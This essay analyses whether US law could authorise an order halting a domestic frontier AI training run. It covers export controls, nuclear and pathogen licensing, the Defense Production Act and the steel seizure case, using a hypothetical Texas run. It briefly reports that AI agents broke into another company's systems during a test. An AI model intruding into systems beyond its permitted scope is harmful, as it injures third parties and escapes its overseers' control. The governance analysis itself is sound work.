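# Could a Government Lawfully Stop AI Training at Home? Export Controls, Emergency Powers and the Missing Statute

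## What an order to stop AI training would have to do

To train an AI model, a developer uses thousands of chips to adjust the model's parameters step by step until its output comes close to what the developer wants. The finished parameters, called the weights, are a long list of numbers, and anyone who has them and enough chips can run the model. Governments already control parts of this business at the border. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and in June 2026 its Commerce Department ordered the developer Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Neither measure required anyone to stop training. Could a government lawfully order a company to stop a training run inside the country, or not to start one? Here, a halt order means a binding instruction of that kind, and a stop power means the legal authority behind it.

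In the United States, as of early October 2026, no federal statute expressly authorizes the government to stop AI training, and Congress wrote the nearest candidates for other purposes. Export law, which Washington has used against AI, covers transfers to foreigners, and a training run may involve none. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a law professor's study of how legal systems interrupt dangerous machinery, finds the same gap. Congress has enacted no regime for stopping AI, and state AI statutes impose duties to report, assess or disclose but give no power to interrupt. Of the forty AI governance instruments that Perez examined in the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, seven contain binding requirements about stopping. Real companies, however, employ foreigners, take foreign money and buy foreign-made chips, and each of those connections might give the government grounds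 to act under some statute.

The question became practical in August 2026, when OpenAI stopped part of its own training. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and its parameters shift to favour the attempts that score well. The pause covered OpenAI's latest models intended for deployment, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer. OpenAI said it paused because its agents had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July, and because its next model, Astra, showed early signs of reaching the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's own safety framework. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller-scale training continued throughout.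 OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August after putting new security requirements in place, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

OpenAI presented all of this as its own decision and mentioned no legal order. A White House official told the news site Axios that the company had "voluntarily informed the administration" of the related delay to Astra's release. A voluntary pause also lasts only as long as the company wants it to. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic had once committed to pausing the training of models whose capabilities outran its ability to control them, but rolled that commitment back in February. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), concludes that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to deal adequately with the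 risks of frontier models, meaning the most capable general ones. ARI campaigns for mandatory federal standards and so has an interest in making the legal gap look wide, but Perez's survey reaches the same conclusion.

### What a run needs, and where an order could take hold

During a training run, chips in a data centre do the arithmetic and draw electricity around the clock. Software feeds them the data, and staff watch for faults, replace failed machines and change settings. At intervals the system saves a copy of the model's weights, called a checkpoint. If an order requires the machines to be switched off but lets the company keep the checkpoint, the company can resume the run from that point later, in another building or another country.

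The government could order the developer itself to stop training. Only this kind of order names the act the government wants to end, and it still applies if the company moves the work. The government could instead order the data centre's operator to stop serving the developer, which works if the developer rents its computing but adds nothing if it owns the data centre. The government can also refuse a shipment of chips, but installed chips need nothing more from their maker, so stopping them means shutting down or seizing equipment. An order aimed at staff, such as one barring some employees from the work, would slow a training run but not necessarily end it, since much of the process is automatic. Cutting the electricity would stop the chips and everything else in the building unless the site has its own generators, and the utility would need legal grounds to disconnect a paying customer.

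### Training, internal use, release and export

The law applies to what a company does with a model, and this section distinguishes four such acts. Training creates or changes the model's weights. Internal use is the developer running the model for its own purposes, such as testing it or having it write code. Release is giving customers access, sometimes by publishing the weights but more often by answering requests over the internet while the weights stay on the company's servers. Export is sending a controlled item abroad or, under the American deemed-export rule, showing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the country.

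American action against models has so far concentrated on release and export, and existing controls fit even those imperfectly. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein examines the June order. When a company serves a model over the internet, the weights never leave its servers, so a control on the weights would miss ordinary users but cover the company's own foreign engineers. He thinks it is far from clear whether remote use of a model counts as an export at all. Also in June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a government power to "block or deter deployment" of dangerous models, but that power would not cover training either.

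Harm can occur before release, as the July break-in showed, and OpenAI's response to it shows that the first two acts can be paused separately. The company first paused inference, which means running a model as opposed to training it, in research clusters where the model could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then paused reinforcement learning as well. An order confined to "training" would have covered only the second pause. Reinforcement learning starts from a model that an earlier computation has already produced, so a statute that defined training as that earlier computation would not have covered the runs that OpenAI held back. "Training run" here therefore includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

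### The example run

Whether a law "covers AI training" depends on facts that general arguments tend to leave out. The hypothetical case below supplies one specific set of those facts.

- A company organised under US law trains a frontier model with 10^27 computing operations.
- The data centre stands in Texas.
- The chips came from a factory in Taiwan and are already installed.
- A third of the company's researchers are foreign nationals.
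- A foreign state's investment fund owns 5% of the company.
- No weights leave the building.

Some of these facts are purely domestic, but others (the imported chips, the foreign researchers and the fund) are the foreign connections that several statutes require before the government may act. The company has not yet released the model.

The size of the run also limits how much time the government has. If each chip performs 10^15 useful operations a second, a round number chosen for simplicity, the run takes 10^12 chip-seconds. A cluster of 100,000 chips would finish it in 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days, and a cluster of 200,000 would finish it in about 58 days. A legal procedure that takes a year cannot stop this run, though it might stop a later one.

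### Where the authority has to come from

A US agency may order only what a statute allows. The President can direct agencies to use the powers they have, but an executive order does not by itself give the Commerce Department a new power over a private company. The most recent order on frontier models, Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, does not purport to do so. Perez quotes its section 3(c), under which nothing in that section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing new models.

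A company that received a halt order could obey it, negotiate or sue. In court it would argue that the order exceeded the agency's statutory authority. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. The company might also argue that the agency had acted arbitrarily, without reasons that the evidence supports. It would also ask for a preliminary injunction, which would suspend the order while the case goes on. In deciding whether to grant one, judges consider whether the company will probably win, whether it would meanwhile suffer harm that money cannot repair, the balance of hardship between the two sides, and the public interest.

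The litigation over tariffs shows how such a challenge runs. President Trump had imposed the tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the statute behind most US sanctions. Two small businesses sued in a federal district court and won a preliminary injunction because the court found that the Act did not authorise tariffs. Five others, with twelve states, won for the same reason in the Court of International Trade. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court agreed that the Act gives no such power, but threw out the first suit because the businesses had brought it in the wrong court. The lower courts had meanwhile suspended their rulings pending appeal, so the government went on collecting the tariffs until 20 February 2026, 324 days after the President announced the broadest of them. A halt order that survived for 324 days, lawful or not, would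 last almost three times as long as the example run. The company would have a good argument for irreparable harm, since the government could not refund a lost year of research as it can a tariff. The government would cite national security, a subject on which judges are cautious.

A second obstacle is the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency claiming a power of extraordinary economic or political significance to point to clear authorisation from Congress. Courts are especially wary when the agency finds the power in an old statute that nobody had read that way before. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026), Chief Justice Roberts and two colleagues relied on the doctrine in the tariff case, three others in the majority thought ordinary reading of the text was enough, and the three dissenters found the authorisation clear.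 Roberts refused to exempt emergency statutes from the doctrine, but only two other justices joined that part of his opinion, so it does not bind lower courts.

How strongly the doctrine would constrain a halt order depends on the order's scope. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) have no doubt that it applies to a scheme under which developers need approval for their models, and they conclude that no existing agency can impose restrictions so early in development. This conclusion runs against their own wishes, since they favour such restrictions and Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of catastrophe from AI. A single order to a single company is a smaller claim of power, and the government would surely say so. The company would reply that an agency able to stop one training run can stop any of them.

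Timing favors the single order in any case. Mark and Scher count up to 90 days for White House review of a significant proposed rule, 30 to 60 days for public comment and up to 90 days for review of the final version. If both reviews take the full 90 days, the process lasts 210 to 240 days, not counting drafting, while the training run lasts 116. Agencies can skip the comment period for good cause, or where a rule concerns military or foreign affairs, but courts read the good-cause exception narrowly.

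### What the 2024 survey of existing law found

In *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) at the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, made the fullest search for powers that the government already has. They asked whether it could track and license AI hardware and the creation and spread of frontier models without new legislation, and their short answer was no. They then ranked eleven groups of authorities by promise, deliberately including long shots. The top five were the Defense Production Act, export controls, emergency economic powers, funding conditions and consumer protection law. For each group, they estimated how likely the government was to use it, but declined to estimate whether that use would survive a lawsuit. The memorandum predates both the tariff ruling and the revocation of President Biden's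 2023 executive order on AI, which had relied on two of the top five.

Their "no" concerns a licensing regime, which must cover every developer permanently. A halt order need cover only one run for a time, so a power too narrow for licensing might still be enough. Three of the surveyed authorities are worth trying on the Texas company straight away because they require neither a foreign connection nor an emergency.

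Copyright differs from the other routes because the government would not be the one suing. Bullock and colleagues describe a worst case for developers in which a court forbids the use of copyrighted works in training and awards statutory damages of up to $150,000 for each work infringed. The dataset at issue in the suits against OpenAI contains more than 100,000 works, so the maximum damages would exceed $15 billion. Such a ruling could briefly halt large training runs across the country, though they doubt that Congress would let the halt last. The injunction would apply only to the copyrighted data, so the Texas company could start training again with data it had licensed.

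Federal contracts offer the government more control. Courts generally let the President attach conditions to contracts if the conditions are reasonably close to the goal of economical and efficient procurement. One condition could forbid contractors to train frontier models without prescribed safeguards, but a company could avoid it by declining the contract. To address this, the survey suggests forbidding contractors to deal with companies that do not comply, a step it calls novel and aggressive but likely to hold up in court. Even then, the Texas company would risk losing business partners but would not be ordered to stop training.

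The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has come closest to undoing a training run. In several settlements it has required companies to delete models developed with illegally collected data. It can also act against "unfair" practices before any harm occurs, if the practices are likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs. Careless development of a dangerous model might qualify, and according to the survey, the Commission could build something like a licensing regime through settlements in such cases. The Texas company would be a poor first target because it has broken no data law on the facts given and its model has no consumers yet.

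## Licences to possess nuclear material and dangerous pathogens, 1946 to today

Congress has twice given federal officials the power to stop private work inside the country without waiting for an accident, an emergency or a foreign buyer. One set of laws covers the material that fuels reactors and bombs, and the other covers germs and toxins that could serve as weapons. Both ban possession and let an agency license exceptions. An official can stop the work by suspending the licence, which puts the holder back under the ban. These laws do not cover chips, so they do not reach the Texas run, but they show how a stop power works when Congress writes one on purpose.

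### The Atomic Energy Acts

The United States started with government ownership. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* gave all fissionable material, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium, to a new Atomic Energy Commission and promised compensation to previous owners. Sixty days after the Act took effect, it became unlawful to possess the material without the Commission's authorisation. The Commission could distribute it for research, medicine or licensed industrial use, but never in amounts that would let an applicant build a bomb.

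A second Atomic Energy Act, passed in 1954 and still in force, let private companies into the nuclear industry under licence. Section 57, codified as *Unauthorized dealings in special nuclear material* (2019), forbids anyone to possess plutonium or enriched uranium without a licence. Section 101 forbids anyone in the United States to manufacture, possess or use a reactor without one. Both sections mention imports, exports and interstate commerce, but unlicensed possession is unlawful by itself. A company that built a reactor in Texas from Texan parts, for its own use, would still need a licence.

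Quantity mostly decides how strict the conditions are. The Commission must set its licensing criteria by the material's physical characteristics, its amount and its intended use, and must distribute it on terms that prevent any user from building a weapon, under section 53 in the U.S. Code. It may exempt small amounts only after finding that the exemption would endanger neither national security nor public health. The numbers themselves are in the regulations of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over civilian licensing in 1975. The tightest security rules begin at 5,000 grams, counted as follows:

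grams of uranium-235 + 2.5 × (grams of uranium-233 + grams of plutonium)

Uranium-235 counts only in uranium enriched to at least 20%. Two kilograms of plutonium alone reach the limit. A site holding three kilograms of such uranium-235 and one kilogram of plutonium scores 5,500.

### How the NRC shuts a reactor

*Orders*, section 2.202 of the NRC's rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, sets out the procedure for suspending a licence. The agency serves an order stating the alleged violations, or the hazardous conditions or other facts it considers sufficient grounds for suspension. The company has 20 days to answer under oath and may demand a hearing. The order can take effect at once, before any hearing, if the agency finds that public health, safety or interest requires it or that the violation was wilful.

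The company can ask the hearing's presiding officer to lift the order's immediate effect, arguing that the agency acted on suspicion or error rather than adequate evidence. NRC staff have five days to respond and must persuade the officer that the evidence is adequate. The reactor stays shut in the meantime, because the officer may not suspend the order while considering the request. Even a ruling in the company's favour has no effect until the commissioners have dealt with it. If the officer upholds the order's immediate effect, that ruling is the agency's final action on the point, which a company normally needs before it can go to court.

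In 1987 the NRC used its power to stop a plant immediately, under an earlier version of these rules. On 24 March a regional office learned that control room operators at Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, had been sleeping on duty. An investigator interviewed staff through the weekend, according to an NRC memorandum. On 31 March the agency ordered the one running reactor to shut down within 36 hours (the other was already down for refuelling). According to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987), operators had slept or neglected their duties for at least five months, and managers either knew or should have known.

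None of those findings concerned a fault in the reactor. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers* quotes Victor Stello, the NRC official who issued the order, as writing that the agency "lacks reasonable assurance" that the company would run the plant safely. Before asking to restart, the company had to submit a plan for complying with NRC requirements. The commissioners voted 3 to 0 to lift the order two years later, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*. The Los Angeles Times' *A-Plant Faces Record Fine of $1.25 Million* reported that the NRC also proposed a fine of that amount, then its largest ever.

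The shutdown deadline came about eight and a half days after the tip. If officials received a similar tip on the first day of the Texas run and moved as quickly, they would stop the run with more than nine-tenths of the computation still to do. But the NRC could move quickly because its rules, written years earlier, required licensed operators to be alert, so the investigator mainly had to find out whether they were asleep. An AI regulator with no such standards would first have to decide what counted as unsafe and then defend that decision.

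The NRC can also issue orders against individuals. In 2006 it barred a former employee of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio from the nuclear industry for five years, effective immediately, according to the Federal Register (2015).

### Restricted Data and the hydrogen bomb article

The Atomic Energy Acts control knowledge as well as material. "Restricted Data" means all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on producing special nuclear material (the Acts' term for plutonium and enriched uranium) or on using it for energy, unless the government has released the data. The lawyer James Goodale (1979), in *Born Classified*, explained that, unusually, the government need not show that anyone had classified the information or leaked it. A private person who works out a weapon design alone can therefore hold Restricted Data from the moment of discovery.

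The government tested that theory in 1979, when the magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish Howard Morland's article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland said he had used only public sources. The Energy Department offered to help rewrite the sensitive parts, the magazine refused, and the government sued. Judge Robert Warren temporarily barred publication on 9 March and granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March.

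In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Warren of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin based his reasoning on what he called a "disparity of risk". A wrong ruling against the magazine would seriously infringe its freedom of speech but could be corrected later, while a wrong ruling against the government might help cause a nuclear war, which could not be undone. He doubted that the article would let anyone build a bomb in a basement, but thought it could save a medium-sized country time. In 1971 the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Warren wrote that the most vital difference between the two cases was that Congress had passed a specific statute covering the information in the magazine's article. He added that the danger would have justified an injunction even without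 the statute.

The restraint on *The Progressive* lasted six months and nineteen days, according to *The H-Bomb Case*. It ended because other people published the secret. Physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator listing public sources that revealed it. The Energy Department classified the letter, but seven newspapers printed it anyway. After a newspaper published another letter disclosing the secret, the government dropped the case, an appeals court vacated the injunction, and the magazine ran the article in November, according to the Free Speech Center's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*.

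Model weights are easier to contain than the idea behind a bomb, because an outsider cannot reconstruct them from published sources. A law that treated weights as Restricted Data could work while the only copies were on one company's servers, but would fail once someone posted them. Training methods are harder to contain, since researchers publish them and take them to new jobs. Existing law barely applies to the Texas run. If the model learned to explain warhead design, disclosing its answers might break the Act. But the offence is communicating, transmitting or disclosing the data, and a run confined to one building does not obviously do any of these.

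### The select agent programme

American law on dangerous pathogens began by regulating transfers. In 1995 an Ohio man ordered plague bacteria by mail, and in 1996 Congress told the health department to list dangerous agents and regulate their shipment. A laboratory that already held anthrax but did not ship it had no duty to register. In 2002, after anthrax sent through the mail had killed five people, Congress closed this gap by requiring registration for possession and use as well. Export controls on AI now have much the same gap as the 1996 law.

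The list of "select agents" in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Select Agents and Toxins* has 36 entries chosen by the health department and eight that it shares with the Agriculture Department, including Ebola, smallpox, anthrax and ricin. The rules cover nine toxins only when a researcher in charge has more than a set amount, ranging from 1 milligram for botulinum neurotoxin to 1,000 for ricin and 10,000 for T-2 toxin. They cover live bacteria and viruses in any amount, which makes sense because a small sample can be grown into a large one. They also cover genetic material that can produce an infectious form of a listed virus. The government can exclude a weakened strain, but the rules apply again if anyone restores its virulence. A licensing law for AI would need a similar provision for a small, permitted model that someone later trains into a dangerous one.

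To register, a laboratory applies to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) or to the Agriculture Department's inspection service. The Attorney General assesses the security risk of the laboratory, the official it makes responsible for compliance, and anyone who owns or controls it. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Restricting access to select agents and toxins; security risk assessments* also requires approval for each employee who will handle the agents. A certificate lasts at most three years and covers one physical location, named agents and named activities. The laboratory needs permission to change any of these, and inspectors can arrive unannounced.

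Under rules like these, every researcher at the Texas company would need vetting. The law bars some people outright, including most nationals of countries the US designates as sponsors of terrorism. The foreign fund would probably escape the ownership check, which covers only those who own at least 50% of the company or have a managerial role in it. A company that moved a saved checkpoint to a second data centre would need approval before resuming training there.

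Even a registered laboratory needs specific approval under section 73.13 of the same rules before giving a select agent a drug resistance that it does not acquire naturally and that could make the disease harder to control. It also needs approval to make DNA that encodes the most lethal toxins. Without approval, the laboratory may not run the experiment or keep what it produces. This is the nearest existing American rule to a ban on unapproved training runs, because it applies to research that creates something more dangerous than its starting material.

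The government may suspend a registration if the laboratory breaks the rules, if suspension is necessary to protect public health, or if a law enforcement or intelligence agency reasonably suspects the holder of links to terrorism or of being an agent of a foreign power. The laboratory must then immediately stop using the agents, secure them and follow instructions about what to do with them. A halt order for AI that copied only the duty to stop use would leave the company with its checkpoint. Knowingly possessing a select agent without registration is a federal crime punishable by up to five years in prison.

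The CDC used this power against Texas A&M University in 2007. A laboratory worker there had caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease, in February 2006, and the university had not reported it. The CDC learned of the infection only in April 2007, after a campaign group, the Sunshine Project, requested the university's records. By the end of June the agency had suspended all the university's work with select agents, and in 2008 the university paid $1 million to settle the matter. The CDC could have stopped the work sooner, but it did not know it had a reason to. At Peach Bottom too, the government acted only after someone came forward, so a stop power for AI would probably depend on whistleblowers and reporting duties as much as on inspectors.

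### Gain-of-function research: stopping the money

The US government has restricted gain-of-function research mostly through funding. This research changes a pathogen in ways that may make it spread more easily or cause worse disease. In October 2014 the Obama administration stopped new federal funding for such work on influenza, SARS and MERS, and asked researchers already doing it to pause voluntarily, whether or not they had federal funding. The pause lasted until December 2017.

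In May 2025 President Trump ordered another pause on federally funded research of this kind. He also told officials to write a strategy for research without federal money and to send him a legislative proposal for any authority they lacked. Many of the viruses concerned are not select agents, so a privately funded laboratory could lawfully have kept working on them through either pause. The Texas company could likewise continue through a funding pause, which would stop university projects that depend on federal grants but not the largest privately financed runs.

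### Copying the design for AI

A licensing requirement changes who loses from delay. Under the ordinary statutes discussed so far, a training run continues while officials write and defend their order, but a licensing law prevents the run from starting until officials approve it. A slow agency therefore holds up the developer. For a run of 116 days, this could matter more than the wording of the safety standard. Delay is also the main practical objection to licensing, because an agency that takes a year over each application in effect imposes a moratorium that Congress never voted for.

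Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed this design to the Senate in May 2023, suggesting a new agency that would license AI work above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, explained why such a law might be enforceable. Large amounts of computing power are detectable, regulators can count them and deny people access to them, and very few companies make the chips. Fissile material shares these properties.

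*Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues against the proponents that training costs fall too quickly for any licensing system to keep capable models out of circulation. It adds that licences would concentrate the industry in a few companies whose faults everyone would then share. The concern about incumbents is reasonable, since Altman runs one, but it is partly a drafting problem. The 1946 Act required the Commission to refuse a licence, or attach conditions to it, where the licensed activity might foster a monopoly. The argument about falling costs is harder to answer.

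In 1946 Congress could take ownership of the country's fissionable material because the government had made nearly all of it. Plutonium is also scarce, and only a few kinds of plant can make it. By contrast, companies have already installed millions of AI chips, which also run weather models and drug research. Buying them all out would cost an enormous sum and disrupt work that nobody considers dangerous.

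Licensing can work, however, even when the controlled material is not scarce. Anthrax lives in soil and castor beans contain ricin, and the select agent rules exclude agents in their natural environment. That programme works because laboratories want to operate lawfully, unregistered possession is a crime, and handling the agents takes skill. A frontier AI developer would find it harder to hide than a microbiologist storing pathogens in a freezer, because of its payroll and enormous electricity bill.

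A statute could therefore leave chips unregulated and require approval for the training run, as the rule on restricted experiments does for pathogen research. The usual proposal, found in several current bills, is a threshold in computing operations. Such thresholds go out of date as algorithms improve. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14. At the central rate, after two years and three halvings, a developer could match the Texas model with 1.25 × 10^26 operations instead of 10^27, and a law that still licensed runs only from 10^27 would miss it. Sara Hooker (2024) raises a more basic objection in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, arguing that the link between computation and risk is too uncertain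 and changes too fast for such thresholds to work.

The older regimes allow their lists to be updated. The NRC can designate a new special nuclear material with the President's written assent and 30 days' notice to Congress. The health department must review the select agent list at least every two years, and the Federal Register's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins; Biennial Review* (2012) sorted the agents into tiers. Two years is slow for AI if the estimate of three halvings is roughly right. A statute could let an agency lower the threshold more often, but each reduction would cover more ordinary models as well as dangerous ones.

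Transition periods create a similar problem. When the health department added the SARS virus to its list in October 2012, it gave existing holders 60 days to report what they had and unregistered holders 180 days to comply with the rules. An AI law with the same 180-day period would let the Texas company finish its run with two months to spare. The 1946 Act also exempted research and development from its licensing requirement for using atomic energy, though researchers still needed permission to hold the material. Training a frontier model is research and development, so an AI law that copied that exemption would not require a licence for the training at issue here.

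## The Defense Production Act and other emergency powers over industry, 1950 to 2026

Congress passed the Defense Production Act (DPA) in September 1950 to get factories to make more steel, aircraft and ammunition for the Korean War, which had begun in June. It wrote the licensing laws for plutonium and anthrax for a different purpose, to keep dangerous materials in few hands. The DPA covers almost every industry, requires no foreign connection and applies to companies that have never held a federal licence, so it is a natural place to look for a power to stop AI training.

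The original Act had seven titles. Congress let the titles on price and wage ceilings, labour disputes and credit expire, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. The title that let the President requisition private property lapsed in 1953. Congress formally repealed all four in 2009, according to notes in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* (2023). The remaining titles are Title I, on priorities and allocation; Title III, on financial incentives; and Title VII, which contains the definitions and various other powers.

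### Whether the Act is in force

Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it, which Congress has done at least 53 times. Those provisions lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991, and again in October and November 2025. Congress then revived them until 30 January 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2025), and in December 2025 extended them to 30 September 2026 (updated report, 2026).

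The Act appears to be in force until 11 December 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026), a draft for a stopgap funding bill, moved the expiry to that date, and GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the stopgap became law in early September. In October the administration announced it would spend $150 million under the Act on petrol and diesel production, so it evidently considers the Act still in force. As of late November, Congress had not yet written the next stopgap, according to Defense Daily's *White House Seeks Exemptions In Next CR For Munitions Boosts*.

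These short renewals matter to anyone relying on the Act for a halt order, because the latest one added 72 days and the Texas run takes 116. According to the law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse*, agencies cannot issue new priority contracts during a lapse, though they can arguably place further orders under contracts that already have priority.

### Priority contracts

Section 101 of the Defense Production Act, codified in Title 50 of the U.S. Code, lets the President require a company to accept a contract that he considers necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense, and to perform it ahead of all other work. The section does not cover employment contracts, so he cannot use it to reassign the company's researchers.

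An order not to train is not a contract that a company can perform ahead of other work, but a large enough contract could leave no computing capacity for training. Suppose the government orders the use of the Texas company's 100,000 chips for 116 days, or about 278 million chip-hours. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the government would pay about $560 million and occupy the whole cluster for as long as the training run would have taken.

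The Commerce Department's rules let a supplier refuse a priority order for a service that it provides only for its own use and has not sold in the past two years. The Texas company bought its chips to train its own models, so it could refuse unless Commerce directed otherwise. A cloud provider that rents computing to developers could not refuse on this ground, so a developer that rents its chips is easier to displace than one that owns them.

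A court might also ask what the government wanted the computing for. If officials used the chips for weapons simulation, the company would have trouble showing that the contract was improper, even if everyone knew officials were glad the training had stopped. But if they paid $560 million and left the chips idle, the contract would look like a pretext for halting the training.

### Allocation of materials, services and facilities

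The wording of the second half of section 101 is more useful to the government. It lets the President "allocate materials, services, and facilities" in whatever manner, on whatever conditions and to whatever extent he considers necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense. The U.S. Code defines all three terms broadly. Facilities include every kind of building except farms, places of worship and private homes, so the Texas data centre is a facility. Materials include components and products, and therefore the data centre's chips. Services include any effort needed to develop or use a technology item that the President has designated as critical.

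The answer then depends on the meaning of "allocate" and "defense". The Act defines national defense as "programs for military and energy production or construction", military or infrastructure aid to foreign nations, and "homeland security, stockpiling, space, and any directly related activity". The definition also covers some emergency preparedness work and "critical infrastructure protection and restoration". Infrastructure, whether physical or "cyber-based", is critical if its loss would have a debilitating effect on national security, which includes the economy and public health.

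The government's best argument would be that a model more capable than the agents that broke into Hugging Face might break into a power grid. Stopping its training would therefore protect critical infrastructure, and so promote the national defense as Congress defined it. The government would add that the President may allocate "to such extent" as he thinks necessary, and that this could mean allocating nothing.

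This argument has some historical support. In 1942 the War Production Board ordered gold mines that it considered non-essential to close, so that miners and equipment would move to more useful metals. It acted under a wartime statute whose allocation clause Congress largely copied into the 1950 Act. In April 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used section 101 to hold back exports of masks and surgical gloves. The Commerce Department's current rules expressly allow an allocation directive to require a company to stop producing an item, or to prohibit the use of particular materials or facilities.

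The company would answer that each of these bans freed something scarce for a better use. The miners could dig copper and the masks could go to American hospitals, but a halt order would leave the chips idle. Congress's findings in the Act describe diverting materials and facilities "from ordinary use to national defense purposes", and the Commerce rules reserve allocation for shortages that priority contracts cannot solve. The definition of national defense also begins with the word "programs". On this reading, the Act lets the President direct resources towards a programme for protecting infrastructure, but does not let him forbid whatever might threaten it.

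The company has the stronger argument. Allocating something ordinarily means sharing it out, and in the tariff case the Supreme Court was skeptical of large new powers found in old emergency language. The government would have a stronger case if it had a real need for the chips. If it directed the cluster to search for software flaws in power and water systems before attackers found them, it would be diverting a scarce facility to a defence programme, which is what the section describes. Training would stop as a side effect for as long as the need lasted.

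Section 101(b) also bars the President from controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market unless he finds that the material is scarce, critical and essential to the national defense, and that the government cannot meet its needs without dislocating the civilian market badly enough to cause appreciable hardship. Congress added these conditions in the early 1950s, when it generally ended allocation of the civilian economy. An order rationing AI chips nationwide would require both findings, but an order to one company about its own installed chips probably would not, because it would not control general distribution. The findings can be brief. In March 2020 President Trump made them for protective equipment and ventilators in one sentence of an executive order.

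Congress is considering a narrower Title I. H.R. 7688 would let the President use the title only in a formally declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April, but no senator had introduced a companion bill by mid-August. The published version (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would also limit control of the civilian market to one year, with a possible 180-day extension. Neither change would protect the Texas run, because presidents declare national emergencies readily and a one-year limit would come too late.

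Wilful disobedience of a Title I order carries light penalties: a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a frontier developer, though its executives might take the prison term more seriously, and the government can also ask a court for an injunction. Section 707, which does not expire, protects a company that obeys an order from liability for damages resulting from its compliance, even if a court later finds the order invalid.

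### Incentives, voluntary agreements and foreign investors

Title III lets the President offer loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies to increase the supply of things needed for national defense. The October fuel announcement relied on this kind of power, though CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* quoted analysts who said the money would do little for prices because American refineries were already running at capacity. None of these tools compels anyone. The government could try to pay the Texas company not to train, but Congress wrote Title III to expand production, so a subsidy for not producing would be hard to fit within it.

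Section 708, a permanent provision of Title VII, lets the President sponsor voluntary agreements among competitors and gives the participants a defence against antitrust claims. Developers that wanted to slow down together but feared that a joint pause would be an illegal cartel might use it if the President found that a threat to the national defense justified the agreement. The agreement would not bind a developer that refused to join.

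Section 721 gives the President power to suspend or prohibit foreign acquisitions of American companies and some smaller foreign investments, after review by the interagency Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States. The foreign state fund's 5% stake in the Texas company would probably fall outside the committee's jurisdiction unless it came with a board seat, access to technical secrets or a say in important decisions. Even if the stake did qualify, the natural remedy would be to make the fund sell its shares, and the training run would continue under the remaining owners.

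### The steel seizure

If no statute authorises a halt order, the President might claim the power directly from the Constitution. President Truman tried this in 1952. On 8 April, with a steel strike hours away and American troops fighting in Korea, he ordered his Commerce Secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. Truman cited no statute that authorised the seizure. The DPA still had its requisition title then, but the government considered the procedure too slow.

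The companies sued, and in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against the President. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Court that the President's power to issue such an order had to come from an act of Congress or the Constitution, and that it came from neither. Being commander in chief did not entitle him to take private property at home to keep production going.

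Later courts have relied more on Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion, which sorted presidential action by its relation to Congress. A President has the most power when he acts with Congress's express or implied authorisation, because he adds Congress's powers to his own. Where Congress has neither granted nor denied the authority, he acts in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight", where the outcome may depend on events more than on theory. He has the least power when he acts against Congress's expressed or implied will, and courts can then uphold his action only if the Constitution puts the matter beyond Congress's control. Jackson placed the steel seizure in this last category because Congress had provided other ways to take over plants and Truman had followed none of them. In 1947 Congress had also considered and rejected a power to seize plants in labour emergencies.

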